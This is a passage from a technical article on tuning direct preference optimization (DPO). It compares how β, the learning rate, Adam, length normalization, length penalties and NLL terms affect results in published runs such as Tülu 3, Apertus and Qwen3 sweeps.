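| Margin m | Weight at β = 0.01 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0049 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

With β = 0.5, the first step is five times larger than with β = 0.1. At a margin of 5, a pair has the same weight under both settings, and at a margin of 20 it has almost no influence with β = 0.5. With β = 0.01, the weight hardly shrinks as the margin grows, but it is small throughout. A small β therefore lets the model move far from the reference only if the run is long enough or the learning rate high enough.

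Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA and plain stochastic gradient descent, using the same learning rate for every β. The size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. The model moved furthest from the reference at β = 0.002, where its divergence reached 0.83 per token. The divergence was 0.54 at β = 0.01, and the model stayed close to the reference at the smallest values of β, even though a smaller β penalizes divergence less.

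To explain the peak, Kruzhilov assumes that a pair stops having any real effect once its weight falls below some threshold τ, which stands for noise in the gradients and the limited length of the run. Setting βσ(−βm) equal to τ and solving for m gives the margin at which training effectively stops:

$$m^{*} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

If β is at most 2τ, the first gradient is already too weak for training to start. As β increases beyond 2τ, the final margin rises to a maximum near β = 4.6τ and then shrinks. In a denser sweep on the same data, the measured margins roughly followed this curve.

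The same coupling makes loss curves misleading. The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin, so a run with half the β and twice the margin has the same loss. In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback experiments, one run used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻³, and another used β = 0.02 with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about three, and their length-controlled AlpacaEval scores differed by about 14 points.

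Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1+e^{-\beta m}}{2}\right)$$

This loss has the same optimal model as ordinary DPO, but a pair's weight is now σ(−βm), which starts at ½ whatever β is. This makes tuning easier, because the learning rate alone sets the size of the first step, while β sets how quickly a pair loses influence as its margin grows. Under plain gradient descent, the new loss should reproduce ordinary DPO when its learning rate is β times the old one. In eight paired runs on human preference data, Kruzhilov found no significant difference between the two losses on AlpacaEval or IFEval.

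### What changes under Adam

Developers rarely use plain gradient descent for language models. They use Adam, or its close relative AdamW, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the typical size of that gradient. If β multiplies every gradient, it multiplies both quantities and cancels. Kruzhilov writes the resulting step as

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat g}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon/\beta}$$

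Here η is the learning rate, and ĝ and v̂ are the running averages of the gradient and its square with β factored out. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. β remains only in the term ε/β, which is negligible unless β is tiny. Kruzhilov estimates that halving the first updates would have required a β as low as about 10⁻⁵ in one AdamW run and 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ in another. The usual values of β, 0.01 and up, are at least roughly a thousand times larger.

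Under Adam, the learning rate almost alone sets the size of the early steps. This is why Apertus could use β = 0.1 in one stage and β = 25 in another without a 250-fold change in step size. The remaining effect of β is on how soon a preference pair loses influence. Adam can undo some of that too, because it divides each update by the square root of the average squared gradient, which scales the updates back up if every pair weakens at once. But with common settings that average reaches back about 1,000 steps, half the length of many DPO runs, so the correction comes late.

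A low learning rate and a high β are therefore different precautions that can partly stand in for each other. An early Tülu 3 experiment illustrates this well. Ai2's team trained an SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback with length-normalized DPO. With β = 5, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and three epochs, the average benchmark score fell from 55.7 to 53.4. Changing any one of the three settings removed the loss:

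| β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 55.7 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

Lowering β to 2 instead, with the other two settings unchanged, cut the average to 46.8. Raising β to 15 only brought the model back to its starting score, while the shorter run improved on that score. These are single runs, but they suggest that a high enough β can prevent harm without improving the model.

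### When a lower rate costs performance

Ai2's team also tested learning rates for Tülu 3 70B. They had expected to need a lower rate than for the 8B model, by analogy with SFT, where developers commonly lower the rate and enlarge the batch for bigger models. The average scores were:

| Preference data | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier mix | 71.06 | 71.12 | 71.17 | 72.74 |
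| Best 70B mix | Not reported | Not reported | 74.35 | 71.14 |

On the earlier mix, every rate below 5 × 10⁻⁷ scored about 1.6 points lower than 5 × 10⁻⁷. On the best mix, 5 × 10⁻⁷ scored 3.2 points lower than 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the team chose 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the released model. Nobody reported results for lower rates on the best mix, so 2 × 10⁻⁷ may not be the best rate. The reversal between mixes is the more useful result, because it means that changing the preference data alone can change which of two rates works better.

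A learning rate that is too low barely changes the model, so the worst outcome is usually a wasted run, whereas a rate that is too high can leave the model worse than it was before training. A developer who can do only one run therefore has good reason to err on the low side.

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger search for Apertus. They trained the SFT checkpoint of the earlier Apertus 1.0 8B with standard offline DPO, using every combination of four learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, five values of β from 0.01 to 1, and three batch sizes from 128 to 512. Of the ten best of these 60 runs, seven used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, two used 1 × 10⁻⁶ and one used 1 × 10⁻⁷. None of the ten used a β of 0.5 or more.

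The best run had β = 0.05, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 512. It raised the average over 16 benchmarks by 4.1 points, from 47.8 to 51.9. The tenth-best run was 0.5 points behind, so the exact choice of settings among the top ten made little difference.

Xu's team concluded that batch size mattered little, since all three sizes appear among the top ten. It may still interact with the learning rate. Both successful runs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ used the largest batch, and the one at 1 × 10⁻⁷ used the smallest. One would expect this if larger steps compensate for fewer updates, but three runs are too few to establish it.

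The highest learning rate in the grid was 1 × 10⁻⁶, so the grid can't show where damage begins. About half of the best run's average gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 5.1 to 37.7. Without that benchmark, the average gain would have been about 2.2 points instead of 4.1. The same run lost 2.1 points on IFEval and 14.1 on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing hateful statements. All ten of the best runs lost points on ToxiGen.

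Settings also failed to carry over from one Apertus model to another. For online DPO, the best 8B setting was a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.1. When the team applied it to the Apertus 1.0 70B SFT checkpoint, the average answer shrank from 280 to 160 tokens. The coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3 and the mathematics score from 27.2 to 20.7. The overall average still rose by 1.3 points because gains in chat, safety and other areas outweighed these losses.

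A learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.25 kept the coding score at 60.0, raised the mathematics score to 28.7 and improved the overall average. The team changed the learning rate and β together, so the experiment doesn't show which change prevented the damage. In the team's length-normalized runs, training also withstood a larger learning rate when β was larger.

### Five sizes of Qwen3

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026) examines how these settings depend on model size. The researchers gave five Qwen3 base models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the same SFT. They then ran standard DPO for one epoch on about 259,000 pairs from the dataset behind Olmo 3 7B Instruct. They trained every model with all nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three β values (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). Further settings for each size brought the total to 70 runs,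 which they scored on four chat benchmarks and seven fixed-answer benchmarks.

At 4B, the best and worst settings in the main comparison were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the better model should win about 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons. The best setting gained 176 points over the SFT checkpoint, so the worst ended roughly 120 points below that checkpoint. Every run used AdamW, one epoch and a learning rate below Llama 3's, so a conventional-looking recipe could still make the model worse.

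The best learning rates at each size were:

| Model size | All 11 benchmarks | Chat benchmarks | Fixed-answer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ * | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.7B | 8 × 10⁻⁶ * | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ * |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ * | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ * | 4 × 10⁻⁶ * |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ * |

An asterisk marks the highest or lowest rate that the researchers tried at that size, so the true optimum may lie outside the range.

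Over all 11 benchmarks, the best learning rate fell twentyfold from 1.7B to 14B, after rising between the two smallest models. This broadly supports the habit of lowering the rate for larger models. The fixed-answer benchmarks didn't follow the trend. At 8B and 14B, their average peaked at the highest rate tested, ten times the best rate for chat, so smaller steps weren't the safer choice for skills such as arithmetic. But the fixed-answer group also includes IFEval and the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, which preference training may improve directly, so its average is not a pure measure of what a model retains.

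The β results are less informative. In 12 of the 15 cases in the table, the best value was 0.01, the lowest the researchers tried. The grid did not include 0.1, the value that Zephyr and Llama 3 used.

### Why settings transfer poorly

The ranking of settings changed with model size, so a developer can't assume that settings tuned on a small model will suit a large one. For chat scores, the rankings agreed between 0.6B and 1.7B (correlation 0.70) and among the three larger models (0.48 to 0.82), but every correlation between these two groups was negative. By the average over all benchmarks, the best of the nine shared settings at 1.7B was the worst at 4B.

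Changing the preference data had an equally large effect. The researchers repeated the nine settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. At 0.6B, the same setting was best for both datasets. At 8B and 14B, the best setting for each dataset was the worst for the other. A learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ worked best on UltraFeedback at every size, while 1 × 10⁻⁶ worked best on the larger dataset for the two biggest models.

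The researchers attribute this to the data, but the runs also differed in length, with 469 steps on UltraFeedback and 2,031 on the larger dataset. Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so the number of steps times the peak learning rate is a crude measure of how far a run can move the weights. For the 8B and 14B models, the best settings give almost the same product on both datasets, about 0.0019 on UltraFeedback (469 × 4 × 10⁻⁶) and about 0.0020 on the larger dataset (2,031 × 1 × 10⁻⁶).

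The match could be a coincidence, because the grid was coarse and UltraFeedback's best rate was the highest one tested. But without runs of equal length, we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from the preferences themselves.

The researchers also trained each setting only once, so some close rankings may reflect chance. The size trend comes from one model family, and the three added Llama models are too few and too varied to test it. They also kept the SFT learning rate fixed, although a different SFT checkpoint might favor a different DPO rate. The main warning still holds, since a gap of 295 Elo points is unlikely to be noise, but the individual values in the table shouldn't serve as defaults.

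### Cheaper ways to find a rate

Instead of copying a setting, the study proposes starting several runs on the model itself and continuing only the promising ones. After 600 steps, about 30% of the run, the ranking of settings resembled the final one, with a correlation between 0.76 and 0.90 for the four smaller models and 0.63 at 14B. At 4B, the setting that led at step 600 also finished first. The researchers recommend using early scores only to narrow the field, because the rankings sometimes shifted between checkpoints. They also advise selecting settings by benchmark results, since validation loss was a poor guide.

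*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) describes another way to reduce the compute needed to find a learning rate. A language model is a stack of similar layers called blocks. The method trains only the last block at several learning rates, then scales down the best one for training the whole model. Because it works within a single model, it avoids the unreliable step from a small model to a large one.

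The scaling depends on how the computer stores the weights. If training keeps a 32-bit copy of them, the best rate is roughly proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of blocks being trained. If it updates 16-bit weights directly, the best rate is proportional to 1/√k. For a model with 32 blocks, a developer would divide the last block's best rate by 32 in the first case and by about 5.7 in the second.

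Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding. Each block contributes about equally to lowering the loss, so training twice as many blocks at the same rate doubles the effect of a step, and halving the rate cancels the increase. But with 16-bit weights, rounding erases many small updates. Lowering the rate shrinks the updates and also causes more of them to be erased, so cutting the rate by less than half is enough.

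In DPO tests on Llama-3.2-1B with the standard loss and OLMo 2 7B with the length-normalized loss, the best learning rates approximately followed the rule. In a separate SFT test on a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model, searching over 20 learning rates took about a tenth of the computing time of 20 full runs.

A developer using the method for DPO still needs to check the model's actual answers, because the main experiments define the best learning rate as the one with the lowest training loss, and a low DPO loss can accompany worse answers. The experiments also keep β fixed, so the developer would have to choose it separately.

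In these tests, the best learning rate was lower with 32-bit weights than with 16-bit ones, especially for DPO. A developer who copies a published rate from a 16-bit run into a 32-bit run could therefore take steps that are too large, even with the same model, data and β.

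## What does dividing by answer length change?

Zephyr's β of 0.1 and the β of 25 in the offline run of Apertus 1.5 70B look 250 times apart, but for answers of 250 tokens they amount to the same setting. The two teams used different versions of the loss. Standard DPO adds up the change in log-probability over all the tokens of an answer, while length-normalized DPO takes the average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\Delta_w - \Delta_l\right)\right)\right]$$

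$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\frac{\Delta_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta_l}{|y_l|}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here |y_w| and |y_l| are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers. Ai2 adopted the averaged version for Tülu 3 and kept it for Olmo 3. SmolTulu, Apertus 1.5 70B and Limite 1B were also trained with it.

Dividing by answer length tends to shorten a model's answers. It is less clear whether it protects skills such as coding, because most comparisons of the loss with and without this division also changed the effective β or the length of the training run.

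### How long answers come to dominate

Suppose training makes every token of the chosen answer 0.02 log units more likely and every token of the rejected answer 0.02 less likely. If each answer has 100 tokens, the standard margin is 2 + 2 = 4. If the chosen answer has 400 tokens, the margin is 8 + 2 = 10, although the change per token is the same. The averaged margin is 0.04 in both cases. The standard gradient also depends on length, because it sums 400 terms that raise the probability of chosen tokens and only 100 that lower the probability of rejected ones.

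*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* concludes that standard DPO overrates pairs with a longer chosen answer and underrates pairs with a shorter one, which makes models wordy. This argument is a little too simple, because a pair's weight falls as its margin grows, so pairs with long answers lose influence sooner. But early in training, all pairs have nearly the same weight, and long answers change the model most.

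When the rejected answer is longer, training on summed token log-probabilities mostly teaches the model to avoid long text. But chosen answers tend to be longer, which is largely why standard DPO makes models wordier.

To test this, the researchers drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter, and trained the 13B Tülu 2 SFT model on each. The model's average over five fixed-answer benchmarks rose from 49.7 to 51.0 with longer chosen answers and fell to 40.6 with shorter ones, where its IFEval score dropped from 37.2 to 6.0. When they changed the loss to compare equal numbers of randomly sampled tokens from the two answers, the model trained on the subset with shorter chosen answers scored 49.7 on average and 33.9 on IFEval. The data were the same, so most of the drop came from how the standard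 loss handles length.

They also tried averaging on the full dataset, multiplying the result by the mean length of the two answers so that the usual β still applied. This makes it one of the cleaner tests of the division itself. The model's answers averaged 283 tokens, compared with 372 after standard DPO and 262 before training. It scored slightly lower than standard DPO, with 52.4 against 52.8 on the fixed-answer benchmarks and 14.5 against 15.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The researchers preferred their own sampling method, which scored 17.6 on AlpacaEval with 339-token answers, and object that averaging smooths out differences between tokens.

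### What β means after the division

If both answers have L tokens, dividing by length is the same as dividing β by L. For two 200-token answers, β = 5 with normalization equals β = 5/200 = 0.025 without it. The equivalent standard β depends heavily on length:

| Tokens in each answer | Normalized β = 5 equals | Normalized β = 25 equals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
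| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |

By this measure, Tülu 3's β of 5 holds the model much less tightly than Zephyr's 0.1, unless the answers are very short.

The last row matters for reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. *Limite 1B* used β = 5 on reasoning traces in a context of up to 65,536 tokens. At that length, the equivalent standard β would be below 0.0001. The paper uses the averaged loss to keep the preference signal from favoring shorter or longer answers. The run lasted only 140 steps, at a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, six times that of Tülu 3 8B. The paper reports no comparison with standard DPO.

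When the two answers differ in length, no single β in standard DPO has the same effect as dividing by length. With β = 5, a 400-token chosen answer and a 100-token rejected one, each chosen token has a coefficient of 0.0125 and each rejected token has one of 0.05, so the loss puts four times as much weight on each rejected token. Averaging also keeps a pair of essays from outweighing a pair of one-line replies simply because the essays have more tokens.

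Dividing by length also weakens the connection to the theory behind DPO. In the original derivation, β sets the same penalty strength for moving any answer away from the reference. After the division, that strength is β/|y|, so a long answer can move further in total than a short one.

### Tülu 3's test of three losses

The early Tülu 3 runs with different values of β were part of a wider comparison of losses. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) also tried standard DPO and SimPO on the same data, starting from the same SFT checkpoint, which averaged 55.7. Standard DPO scored 55.2. SimPO, which also divides by length and adds a fixed minimum margin, scored 51.8 and 52.9 in its two runs, so dividing by length alone didn't protect the model. Only length-normalized DPO beat the starting checkpoint, reaching 57.3 at best, and the team tuned it further for the released models.

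The result supports the overall recipe more than the length-normalized loss itself. The team tried six settings of length-normalized DPO, two of which beat the checkpoint, but only one setting of standard DPO. The standard DPO run lasted three epochs and the winning run lasted one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

Among the three-epoch runs at the same learning rate, the averaged loss had no clear advantage:

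| Loss | β | Equivalent standard β for 200-token answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized | 2 | 0.01 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized | 5 | 0.025 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized | 10 | 0.05 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized | 15 | 0.075 | 55.7 |
| Standard | 0.1 | 0.1 | 55.2 |

The scores rise as the equivalent β approaches the standard run's β, then level off near that run's score. One would expect this pattern if β mattered a great deal and dividing by answer length mattered little.

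### The study that named LN-DPO

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, gave length-normalized DPO the name LN-DPO. They point out that the log-ratio varies more among longer answers, even though it already compares the model with a reference. To test LN-DPO, they trained Phi-3 Medium on preferences about safety and helpfulness, then used a separate reward model to score its answers to prompts from a different dataset.

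With each method at its best setting, LN-DPO's answers were 15.9% shorter than standard DPO's (about 101 tokens instead of 120). Its KL divergence from the SFT model was 26% lower. Quality was almost the same. LN-DPO's mean reward score was 0.3% higher, and it won 49.5% of direct comparisons and lost 49.0%.

Some of the fall in divergence comes from the shorter answers, because the researchers summed the log-probability differences instead of averaging them. Dividing both totals by mean answer length still leaves a smaller improvement, a reduction of about 12% per token.

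Ahrabian and colleagues also argue that LN-DPO is easier to tune. Standard DPO's performance dropped noticeably from its best run to its 75th-percentile run, while LN-DPO's dropped less. But the LN-DPO search covered a much narrower range, which naturally makes its results more uniform. The standard β values ran from 0.01 to 0.5, and many of those runs barely improved on the SFT model. The normalized values ran from 1 to 3.5, which for 120-token answers corresponds to standard values of only about 0.008 to 0.03.

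LN-DPO also shortened answers less reliably away from the best settings. Among the top quarter of runs, it produced more very long answers than standard DPO. The researchers capped every answer at 256 tokens, so the study can't show how either loss behaves on longer answers.

### Apertus 1.5's larger search

The search that Xu and colleagues ran for Apertus 1.5 is better evidence, because they tuned both losses from the same Apertus 1.0 8B SFT checkpoint. After the 60 standard runs, they tried length-normalized DPO with four values of β from 0.5 to 25 and four learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, all with a batch size of 128. They then extended the search to β = 50 and β = 100. These runs show the main patterns:

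| Run | Average of 16 benchmarks | AlpacaEval | BIG-Bench Hard | MBPP (coding) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 47.8 | 5.1 | 54.1 | 36.0 | 60.1 |
| Best standard run (β = 0.05, rate 5 × 10⁻⁷) | 51.9 | 37.7 | 55.1 | 39.4 | 58.0 |
| Normalized, β = 25, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.4 | 30.2 | 53.6 | 40.2 | 64.1 |
| Normalized, β = 25, rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 52.9 | 26.1 | 55.5 | 39.0 | 64.5 |
| Normalized, β = 5, rate 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 51.9 | 38.8 | 53.6 | 38.2 | 57.9 |
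| Normalized, β = 5, rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 50.4 | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.8 | 58.4 |
| Normalized, β = 100, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 51.0 | 11.7 | 55.4 | 38.6 | 63.4 |

The best length-normalized run gained 5.5 points over the SFT checkpoint, against 4.1 for the best standard run. The normalized run scored lower on chat, so its lead comes from the other benchmarks. Without AlpacaEval, it gained about 4.2 points and the standard run about 2.2. It also lost 5.3 points on ToxiGen, while the standard run lost 14.1.

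The difference in β scale probably doesn't explain all of the normalized run's lead. At a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, standard runs with β = 0.05 and β = 0.1 averaged 51.4 and 51.5, while the normalized run with β = 25 averaged 52.9. A normalized β of 25 is equivalent to a standard β of 0.1 for 250-token answers and 0.05 for 500-token ones, so if typical training answers fell between those lengths, the normalized run's effective β was within the range covered by the standard runs. No other published comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of dividing by length, although each score comes from a single run.

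The run with β = 5 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ shows how a higher average can hide large losses on individual benchmarks. Its AlpacaEval score of 44.1 was the highest of the listed normalized runs, but its scores fell from 54.1 to 32.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, from 36.0 to 29.8 on MBPP, and from 65.0 to 59.6 on HumanEval, the last two of which are coding tests. The overall average still rose by 2.5 points, almost entirely because of AlpacaEval. Over the other 15 benchmarks, the average gain was about 0.1 points, because improvements on tests such as GSM8K offset the losses.

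This run had the same β, learning rate and batch size as the released Tülu 3 8B. Raising β to 25 at the same learning rate avoided most of the damage, leaving the BIG-Bench Hard score at 55.5. So did lowering the learning rate to 1 × 10⁻⁷ with β = 5, which left the score at 53.6.

Of the four original β values, only 25 improved on the SFT checkpoint at the highest learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁶. This may be because, as Kruzhilov argues, β mainly sets how soon a pair loses influence under Adam. Once the averaged margin reaches 0.2, a pair keeps about 54% of its initial weight with β = 5, but only about 1% with β = 25. The larger β lets training take big steps early without continuing to push apart pairs that the model already separates.

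Raising β above 25 mostly limited how much the model learned. The best gain fell to 4.4 points at β = 50 and 3.2 points at β = 100.

### Controlling length in the pairs

Dividing by length can't correct a preference for long answers in the data. If the chosen answers have more introductions, lists and caveats than the rejected ones, a model can still learn to write those things from the averaged loss. For example, Ai2 used length-normalized DPO with β = 5 for *Olmo 3* and still found that preference tuning made the model's answers much longer.

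The GPT judge, one of the two main sources of preference pairs, tended to choose longer answers. In a fifth of the pairs it judged, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The delta-learning pairs, the other main source, had a similar gap. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. It didn't limit the other pairs because long answers help on reasoning tasks.

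The team trained models with several limits, took the best checkpoint for each, and chose among them by weighing benchmark scores against answer length and by trying the models out. Length control made answers much shorter but lowered scores on mathematics tests such as AIME and MATH. Ai2's testers almost always preferred the shorter model.

The length-controlled model scored lower on benchmarks after DPO, but after reinforcement learning it performed better than the model that had started with higher scores. Its training was also steadier. Ai2 suggests that concise answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit during reinforcement learning of the 7B model.

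Balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers may not be enough to keep DPO from making a model's answers longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, where chosen answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76. The model's answers were still about twice as long as those in the data. DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the model's own answers. The bias appeared mainly on text unlike the training data, and a filter on the pairs can only change the training data.

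### Adding a length penalty

Park and colleagues proposed an explicit penalty instead, which keeps the standard margin m and adds a term for the difference in length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta m + \alpha\left(|y_w| - |y_l|\right)\right)\right]$$

The penalty has a plus sign because adding it to the margin reduces the influence of pairs whose chosen answer is longer. With α = 0.01, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 to the scaled margin, so the pair starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.73.

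In a two-epoch run on the dialogue data, standard DPO nearly doubled the length of the model's answers within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. With the penalty, length hardly changed at first and the win rate kept rising. The final model trained with the penalty beat the standard one with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Another possible explanation for early peaks in DPO training is that the model quickly learns to raise its win rate with longer answers, then improves little on anything else.

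Length penalties can overcorrect. *BA-DPO* (2026) tests several remedies on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. Standard DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens in a 0.5B model and 68 in an 8B one. Park's penalty removed 77% to 89% of the increase, but the model then favored the shorter answer more than the annotators did. The penalty also left the 13B Tülu 2 model's answers shorter than before DPO, at 250 tokens against 262, in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, which confusingly calls it "length-normed DPO".

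The token-sampling method fared worse on MultiPref than in its own paper, producing longer answers than standard DPO at both sizes. A method's effect on length evidently depends on the data. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another modified loss and finds that it must reduce the influence of length on both the chosen and the rejected answer. Applying the change to either one alone gave lower chat scores and weaker length control.

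### What the division leaves unchanged

Length-normalized DPO doesn't guarantee short answers. When Xu and colleagues applied it with β = 25 to the 70B Apertus 1.5 model, whose answers had become very short during reinforcement learning, the average answer length rose from 253 to 501 tokens. The team wanted longer answers, but the same loss could have lengthened the answers of a model that was already wordy.

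Dividing by answer length also does not remove the judge's bias toward longer answers. DPO lengthened Tülu 2's answers, and *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) estimates how much this inflated the model's AlpacaEval results. DPO raised the 70B model's win rate by 8.3 points on the ordinary test, but by 7.0 when the researchers controlled for length. For the 7B model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2. Length therefore accounted for about a sixth of the 70B model's gain and a third of the 7B model's. *BA-DPO* reports that the judge ranked its 8B models in exact order of answer length. Shortening a model's answers may therefore lower its chat scores even if the answers are no worse.

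Averaging also doesn't stop the chosen answer from losing probability. In the earlier worked example, the chosen answer lost 5 log units and the rejected one lost 25. If both have 200 tokens, the averaged changes are −0.025 and −0.125, a margin of 0.1. With β = 5, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474 even though the chosen answer has become less likely. Dividing by length doesn't change whether an answer gains or loses probability, so a builder who wants the chosen answer to stay likely has to add another term to the loss.

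## Does adding a likelihood term for the chosen answer help?

The usual way to keep the chosen answer likely is to add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, the same loss used in SFT, to the DPO loss. It rewards the model for giving the chosen answer a high probability, regardless of the rejected answer's probability. DPO training for several large open models, including Llama 3, used this term.

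The likelihood term clearly helps when a model trains on its own checked solutions to mathematics and science problems. On general chat data the results are mixed, and other strong models were trained without it. One drawback is that the model learns to imitate the chosen answers even when they are no better than its own.

### How the combined loss works

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, wrote the combined loss as

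$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO+NLL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

The coefficient α sets the strength of the NLL term. Pang's team divided the chosen answer's log-probability by its length, while other researchers add it up over all the tokens. If c stands for |y_w| in the averaged version and for 1 in the summed one, the gradient for a single pair is

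$$-\left(\beta\sigma(-\beta m)+\frac{\alpha}{c}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;+\;\beta\sigma(-\beta m)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

The DPO weight, βσ(−βm), shrinks as the margin m grows, even if the margin grew only because the rejected answer became less likely. *3D-Properties* (2024) shows that as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the DPO gradient on the chosen answer vanishes, even if that answer is still unlikely. The NLL term adds α/c to the chosen answer's weight. Because α/c doesn't depend on the margin, it keeps pushing the chosen answer's probability up.

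In the earlier worked example, where β = 0.1, the scaled margin reached 2.0 even though the chosen answer had become less likely. At that point the DPO weight has fallen from 0.05 to 0.1 × σ(−2.0), or about 0.012, so most of the push that could restore the chosen answer is gone. An NLL term with α = 0.2 adds 0.2 to the weight if it sums over the tokens, but only 0.001 if it averages over 200 of them:

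| Scaled margin | DPO weight | NLL weight, summed | NLL weight, averaged over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 2.0 | 0.012 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 4.6 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 6.0 | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

When the likelihood term is summed, it supplies most of the weight on the chosen answer from the first step, and training resembles SFT with a DPO correction. When the term is averaged, training is almost pure DPO until the scaled margin reaches about 4.6.

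The same coefficient can therefore describe two very different recipes. To compare coefficients across reports, readers need to know the averaging used in each and the value of β, which scales only the DPO part. Adam largely cancels any factor common to the whole gradient, so the ratio of α to β matters more than α alone.

### What builders report

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives the fullest account of why a team added the term. It reports that chosen and rejected answers both lost probability during DPO, even when the chosen answers were good. The model tended to overfit in longer runs, and a higher score on one test, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a lower score on another, such as MMLU. The team hoped the NLL term would keep the model from drifting far from the preference data, especially because the reference model had not written the answers in that data.

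NVIDIA's DPO stage ran for one epoch on 160,000 pairs, with a learning rate between 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻⁷. The team searched NLL coefficients from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. These are much smaller than Llama 3's 0.2, but NVIDIA's β was also small, between 0.0003 and 0.003. Llama 3's coefficient was twice its β, while NVIDIA's could have been from a three-hundredth of β to about three times β. The report doesn't state whether the term is a sum or an average.

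NVIDIA published scores for each stage:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Reward-aware round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 (released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
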